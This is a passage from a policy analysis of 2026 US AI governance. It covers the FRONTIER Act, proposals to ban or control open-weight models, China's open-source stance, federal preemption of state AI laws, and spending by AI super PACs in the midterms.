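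That sounds like licensing. Weeks earlier, President Trump's executive order on testing frontier models for cyber risks had explicitly barred mandatory licensing, and he had cut a planned 90-day review to 30 days after industry leaders objected, according to the R Street Institute. The order also called for benchmarks to determine which models it covered. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), these were almost certainly unfinished when the letter arrived.

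Opposing licensing laws therefore didn't spare companies from licensing. Anthropic faced a form of it with no published standard and no independent evaluator. A statute could still be worse for these companies, since it would apply to every covered model rather than one. The letter also worked only because Fable 5 was closed.

### Bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Any binding national rules would have to come from Congress, where the FRONTIER Act was the most developed attempt at a bipartisan compromise. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July.

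In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi describes the bill as a national version of the California and New York laws with an added power to shut models down in an emergency. He warns that enforcement would depend on a new under secretary of commerce. If that official did nothing, the states couldn't step in, because the bill would override their laws.

Some opponents feared that the regulator could lower the bill's thresholds far enough to cover open models. thezvi thinks no bill could satisfy these opponents, because a law can't both guarantee that anyone may publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. His argument is sound for models that could cause a catastrophe. But it doesn't cover the worry that the regulator might restrict less dangerous ones, which Congress could address by limiting how far it can move the thresholds.

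By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had released a summary but not the full text. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside companies, had published only an outline. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 expire and have to be reintroduced.

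### What a ban on open weights would have to control

According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that sanctions over Chinese open-weight models were "on the table", and other proposals would have made companies liable for hosting the models. Officials were responding to what they saw as large-scale distillation of American models. Startups objected quickly. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that in a letter of 22 July, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half the founders said they used open-weight models in their products.

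"Banning" these models could mean controlling any of several activities.

| Activity | Who would have to comply | Where control would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers within reach of the law | Foreign developers can still publish |
| Downloading | Hugging Face and similar sites | People can use foreign sites or share copies |
| Selling access to a hosted model | Cloud companies | Customers can turn to foreign hosts |
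| Running a private copy | Anyone with the weights | Officials can't inspect every machine |
| Adapting a model | Anyone who builds on it | A model's origin can be hard to prove |

Governments can most easily control cloud companies, because there are few large ones and they know who their customers are. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many people depend on a company to host them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that don't work and focusing on the firms that provide access to models.

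A ban on hosting would not control smaller models, because people can run them on their own machines. A well-funded attacker could do the same with a large model. The ban would therefore stop most businesses, which have little reason to misuse the models, but miss some of the people it was meant to stop. It could still make large-scale misuse more expensive.

Adapted models are a particular problem for a ban based on nationality. The Atlantic Council asks how such a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a version hosted in Europe. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, so a strict rule would cover a large share of American products. A loose rule would let a company avoid the ban by making small changes to a model.

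In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on exporting the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Just Security argues that controlling exports of published weights by making developers check who downloads them would destroy the open access that makes such models useful and do little about misuse within the United States.

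The Constitution might also limit a ban. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. If courts treated weights as speech, the government would find it harder to justify refusing permission to publish them than requiring a safety report.

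Like mandatory testing, a ban on publishing the weights of American models would do little good unless the models it covered were more capable than foreign open-weight ones.

An essay in Tech Policy Press argues against a ban but would require open-weight developers to reduce foreseeable risks, as closed developers would have to. This requirement would be easier to enforce against American developers than Chinese ones. The US government could bar a Chinese company from the American market for breaking the rule, but it would face the same problems in enforcing the bar.

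### China's position

Whether strong open-weight models remain available depends heavily on the Chinese government. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that the second of Xi's four points was about security and control, and that Xi closed by calling for better measures to prevent losing control of AI. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness and control.

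China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by informal pressure. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 still came out, so officials evidently didn't find the risks unacceptable. The releases also benefit China by spreading its technology abroad, attracting investors and staff, and undercutting expensive American models. Chinese companies with too few advanced chips to serve every customer can let customers run the models themselves.

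Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change it. He wrote in mid-August and didn't discuss GLM-5.3, the model that later built complete attacks in Anthropic's tests. The model's release suggests that Beijing tolerates considerable hacking ability, unless officials only realised afterwards how capable it was.

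The United States has more direct influence over the chips that Chinese developers need. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department addressed a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in foreign data centres. But by May the department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped. Chip controls can slow the training of future models but do not affect weights already published.

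### The fight over state laws

The technology industry wants one national standard, and its attempts to override state laws have mostly failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Connecticut's governor later signed a broad AI law even though the trade group CCIA had asked for a veto.

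The White House then acted against state AI laws without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

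Federal pressure may still have worked where no court had ruled. After Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with one based on notice. EPIC says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House called a Republican's disclosure bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent. Neither case proves the pressure was decisive, since states have their own reasons to abandon a bill.

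The argument for a single standard is mainly about cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warned at a December panel that conflicting rules could drive smaller services out of some states. CCIA has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in the use of AI. This argument is also weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because the California and Illinois laws apply to few companies and overlap a great deal.

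Opponents of preemption worry about how fast AI is changing. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early plan from Obernolte and Trahan. That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November summary replaces this ban with a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand. Illinois, for example, could keep its audit requirement even if federal law had none. Companies would not get the single national standard they want, and courts might have to decide which of two different rules was stricter.

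### Whether voters moved policy

Two networks of political groups together spent more than $110 million on the 2026 midterms. Public First, which Anthropic partly funded, supports stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results soon after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

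| Group | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that voters preferred its policies, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and eight candidates in close races would have a success rate of 83% even if it lost every close race. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races did lose, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

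Both networks largely avoided the general election. The Intercept found that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The largest fight was a June primary in New York, where Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, but one race isn't enough to judge what either group's spending achieved.

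Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in Congress. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. But Democrats also won in places where AI was a less prominent issue, in a national swing that gave them majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Some AI critics would have won on that swing alone. A better test of AI's effect on the results would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who didn't.

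The national swing can't explain Fiefia's victory in Utah, because it came in a Republican primary. Four months after the White House condemned his bill, he beat a sitting senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result shows that a Republican can sponsor AI regulation and still win a primary, though he may have won for other reasons.

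Public demand also can't explain much of the timing. Polls have found large majorities for caution since 2023, while federal policy moved towards regulation, then away from it and partly back. Something else must have changed, such as the party in power, the number of incidents or how much voters cared. The evidence of industry influence is more specific. Trump shortened the testing review after executives complained, and California's bill lost provisions after companies lobbied. The order of events suggests influence but doesn't prove it, because officials may have had doubts of their own.

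Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a direct response to the election. She published her plan to protect stricter state laws 16 days after the vote. But Democrats had just won enough seats to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, so she had less need to compromise on preemption, whatever voters thought about AI.
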